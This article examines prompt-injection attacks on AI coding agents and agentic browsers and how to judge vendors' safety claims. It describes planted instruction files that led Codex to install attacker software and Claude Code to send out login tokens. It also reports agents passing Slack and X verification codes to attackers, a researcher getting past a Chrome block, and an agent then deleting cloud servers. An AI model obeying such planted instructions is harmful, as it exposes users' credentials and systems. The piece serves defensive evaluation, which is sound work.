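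The attack on Codex began with a project that looked like a financial report. The developer asked the assistant to set it up by following the project's instructions, and the assistant offered a link to a page in the project. When the developer clicked the link, the page could read files anywhere on the disk. On the researchers' machine, it collected login keys and access tokens and sent them out. Codex had no check restricting such a page to its own project folder. Claude Desktop and Microsoft's VS Code did, but the page could start a background script that escaped the check.

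OpenAI's December training for Atlas would have done little here. The model contributed by offering the link, but the browser then let an ordinary script read the files. OpenAI also can't simply apply Atlas's ban on running code to Codex, because a coding agent needs to run code.

Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October, and Forever Security had heard nothing from OpenAI since reporting to it on 27 July. Cursor and GitHub had fixed their products in October. Microsoft and Anthropic rejected Forever's reports because developers must first declare that they trust a project. Gal Weizman, who led the research, replied that the tools are unusable without that declaration, so everyone makes it. Anthropic's position is unclear, because it accepted a report that another firm, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever's.

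A second study from Forever Security makes the same point about models. Coding agents are built to obey certain instruction files, and a website can save one to the Downloads folder without the user's permission. Forever found such a file, aimed at Codex, on a customer's computer. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Codex installed the attacker's software in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was harder to fool, but a different file got it to send the user's login token to an attacker about half the time. The attacks had different goals, so the rates don't show which product is safer. But Claude Code's rate is far above any that Anthropic has published for Claude in Chrome with its newer safeguards, so a low rate in the browser doesn't show that Claude is as resistant elsewhere.

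### What each kind of evidence lets a writer say

The table ranks evidence from weakest to strongest. The numbers in the sample sentences are invented.

| Evidence | A sentence it would justify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company asserts an improvement | "The company says it has strengthened the browser against prompt injection." | What changed, and whether it helped |
| The company also explains its method or gives an example | "The company says it found new attacks and trained the agent to resist them." | How often attacks still succeed |
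| The company publishes results in enough detail to interpret them | "In the company's own test of this version, attackers succeeded in 3 of 100 scenarios, with ten attempts at each." | Whether outsiders would do better |
| The original reporter retests a patch and tries variants | "The researchers who reported the attack could not repeat it on this version, and the variants they tried also failed." | Whether other attacks work |
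| Independent attackers who know the safeguard adapt to it and publish the results | "In an independent test, attackers who knew how the safeguard worked got private data out in 3 of 100 scenarios." | Whether more skilled or patient attackers would do better |
| Several independent groups do this over time, and the safeguard holds | "This version has withstood repeated attempts by independent attackers to get private data out." | Other goals, and later versions |

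The order of the middle rows is debatable, because a retest is independent but narrow, and a detailed company test may be more informative. When software enforces a rule, a published code review can replace many test attacks, and would justify a claim such as "outside reviewers found no way for the agent to open local files in this version".

Only the last row counts as "battle-tested", and a product that changes every week may never meet that standard. Claude in Chrome had eight releases between late May and early July. A small rule that stays the same across releases is more likely to meet it than a model or classifier that its developer keeps retraining.

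None of these sentences describes a product as safe. ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers* describes the December update well. Its opening line says that OpenAI had updated Atlas "to boost protection", which gives the purpose of the update without claiming that it worked.

### OpenAI's December 2025 update to Atlas

When OpenAI announced this update, it described its automated attacker and showed one attack, the resignation letter. It did not name the version, list the changes to the other safeguards or give any attack success rates.

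OpenAI found the attacks itself, so no outside reporter could check the fix. The bounty for prompt injection opened three months later. The outside evidence was unfavourable. Zenity reported its Amazon attack to OpenAI in January 2026, along with one that sent phishing messages to everyone in the victim's WhatsApp contacts. In August, SecurityWeek described both as unpatched. It isn't clear whether Zenity ran them on the retrained model, so they don't prove that the training failed.

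This evidence belongs in the second row of the table. A writer could have published: "OpenAI says it trained Atlas's agent to resist attacks it had discovered, but it has not said how often attacks still succeed." OpenAI also wrote that it wanted people to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. That was a goal, and it would have been misleading to present it as a description of the product.

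An adviser could still have told existing users to install the update, because they had no reason to prefer the older model. The adviser would have needed much better evidence to recommend giving the agent access to their email. Atlas has since closed, so the update is no longer a reason to trust anything OpenAI sells.

### Anthropic's current claims for Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports an attack success rate of less than 0.08% for the current configuration, in internal tests that combine attack techniques known to work. It also warns that "the risk is not zero" and that new attacks may fall outside Anthropic's tests.

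The figure is hard to interpret because the page doesn't give the number of attacks, the number of attempts or the mode. Anthropic's November 2025 tests used 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each setup. If the newer test was about that size, a rate below 0.08% means that at most two attacks succeeded. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.08%, a tester would need about 3 / 0.0008 = 3,750 independent attacks with no successes. The page also names Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and 5.5, so a subscriber may not be using the model Anthropic tested.

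The July system card for Opus 5 is better evidence because it reports the number of scenarios and attempts, and the test used professional attackers. A writer should cite it and name the configuration: "In Anthropic's July test, attackers made ten attempts at each of 129 browser scenarios against Opus 5 with auto mode on, and every attempt failed." This is a strong example of the third row.

The independent evidence is older and worse. Zenity reported its malicious-email attack in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic classed the findings as "informative". SecurityWeek reported in August that the findings remained unpatched. The newer classifiers might stop that attack, but this needs a retest.

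Limits on damage are mixed. Administrators can restrict the agent to a list of approved sites, and a 1Password integration lets it sign in without the model receiving the password, though an agent that is already signed in can act without it. The extension couldn't use financial sites during the pilot, but now it can if it asks for permission first.

### Google's claims for Chrome

Google's evidence is mostly about design. Parker was specific about the safeguards and open about what the first version lacked, which is more useful than a general promise of safety. Google Cloud later told business customers that if someone tries to hijack the agent through an injection, the critic "vetoes the action instantly". Parker's account supports only a weaker claim, that the critic vetoes actions it judges to be out of line with the request. Writers should use Parker's claim until someone publishes a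 test of the stronger one.

Google also tests the agent with automatically generated malicious sites. Security researchers write the first attacks, and language models expand on them. Google gives priority to attacks delivered through adverts and social media posts, which reach many people, and to attacks that cause lasting harm, such as payments or stolen passwords. Engineers use the attack success rate to judge each change they make, so Google has the figure and could publish it, but Parker didn't include it. A company considering Chrome Enterprise could reasonably ask for it.

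At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Zenity attacked Chrome's agent by sending it to programs running on the user's own computer. According to Notebookcheck, Chrome tried to block the access, but Zenity quickly got past the block, and the agent then deleted live servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account. Notebookcheck doesn't specify whether Google was among the companies that issued patches.

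In *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026), Zenity's chief technology officer, argues that all these browsers rely mainly on training the model to be safe. His claim is too strong for Chrome, whose fixed list of sensitive sites and limits on web addresses don't depend on training. But Zenity's result shows that at least one of Chrome's blocks was easy to avoid. A writer could say: "Google has designed Chrome's agent to ask before it opens banking sites and to stay on sites relevant to the task, but researchers have got around at least one of its restrictions." Stronger claims about the critic or the page classifier would need published results.

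### Matching the proof to the task

An agent that only reads public pages while logged out requires the least evidence. The likely harm is a misleading summary or wasted time, and a company's own description may be enough if software keeps the agent out of the user's accounts. But being logged out of websites doesn't protect files and programs on the computer. In another of Zenity's attacks, Comet reached AI tools running on the victim's machine and gave the attacker remote control of the machine. An adviser should check that the agent can't open local files or connect to local programs, or suggest using a computer with nothing valuable on it.

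Letting an agent read email is riskier than it sounds, because anyone can send the user a message and access to the mailbox can be used to get into other accounts. In Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome, the attacker requested a login or password reset for the victim's Slack and X accounts, and the agent watched Gmail for the verification codes and passed them on. Before recommending an agent for a main mailbox, an adviser should want a recent independent test by attackers who adapted to the safeguards, and a software limit on where the agent can send data. The public evidence for Claude in Chrome and Chrome's agent doesn't meet that standard. Someone who still wants an agent to handle email could give it a separate mailbox that receives no login codes or confidential messages.

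For payments, even a good attack success rate isn't enough on its own, because the acceptable rate depends on what the user could lose. If an attack succeeds with probability p and costs the user L, the expected loss per attack is

expected loss = p × L

If Anthropic's 0.08% attack success rate is accurate and an agent meets 50 attacks in a year, the expected loss is about 80 cents for someone who gives it a prepaid card with $20 on it, and about $800 for someone who gives it access to $20,000. The real rate against a skilled attacker could be much higher, so the person with more at stake needs a control that the agent can't operate, such as approval in the bank's own app that shows the payee and the amount.

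### Blocking agentic browsers or limiting their use

The technology advisory firm Gartner published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now* in December 2025. Its analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts told heads of security to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists their reasons. Besides prompt injection, they worried that agents might enter passwords on phishing sites or make costly mistakes when buying things for the company, and that employees might have an agent complete their security training. Even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not prevent the buying mistakes or the misuse of agents for training.

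Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called a blanket ban futile because these browsers had already spread throughout companies. This doesn't dispute Gartner's view of the risk, only whether a ban can work. The same objection applies to milder rules, because a company that can't stop employees from installing an agentic browser will find it at least as hard to make them use one only on approved sites.

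The developers advise limited use. OpenAI told Atlas users to stay logged out when they could, check each confirmation and avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which make it easier for planted text to steer the agent. For the Codex extension, it advises against sharing highly sensitive data unless the task requires it and the user is there to review each prompt. Anthropic recommends trusted sites, specific requests and a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts.

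Anthropic's list of uses to avoid is broader than its marketing suggests. The company strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data, or to interact with sites that contain other people's personal information. Taken literally, the last item rules out most mailboxes. Anthropic also tells users they remain responsible for everything the agent does on their behalf.

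Independent researchers' views are closer to Gartner's. Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that "browser agents aren't ready for the public" and that even fairly savvy users shouldn't trust them in a browser that holds their credentials. Stav Cohen of Zenity advises people to assume that an attacker will hijack the agent and to remove any access it doesn't need.

For a bank or a hospital, all of this advice has much the same effect, since Anthropic's list would exclude most of the work that employees might hand over. But a ban requires only one decision by the security department, while the developers' advice requires every employee to judge which sites are trustworthy and notice when the agent behaves strangely, which is harder now that Claude in Chrome approves routine actions by default.

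A company with sensitive data should therefore block agentic browsers by default and allow a named product only for particular tasks on a short list of sites. Anthropic takes a similar approach with organisations that handle American health records under the privacy law HIPAA. Its extension is off by default, and after turning it on, an administrator must still allow specific sites or change the default rule before it can open any site. A default block is also compatible with Gartner's advice, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as blocking these browsers until companies can adequately manage the risks. The evidence doesn't require a ban for individuals who only want help with public web pages and keep the agent out of their accounts and files.
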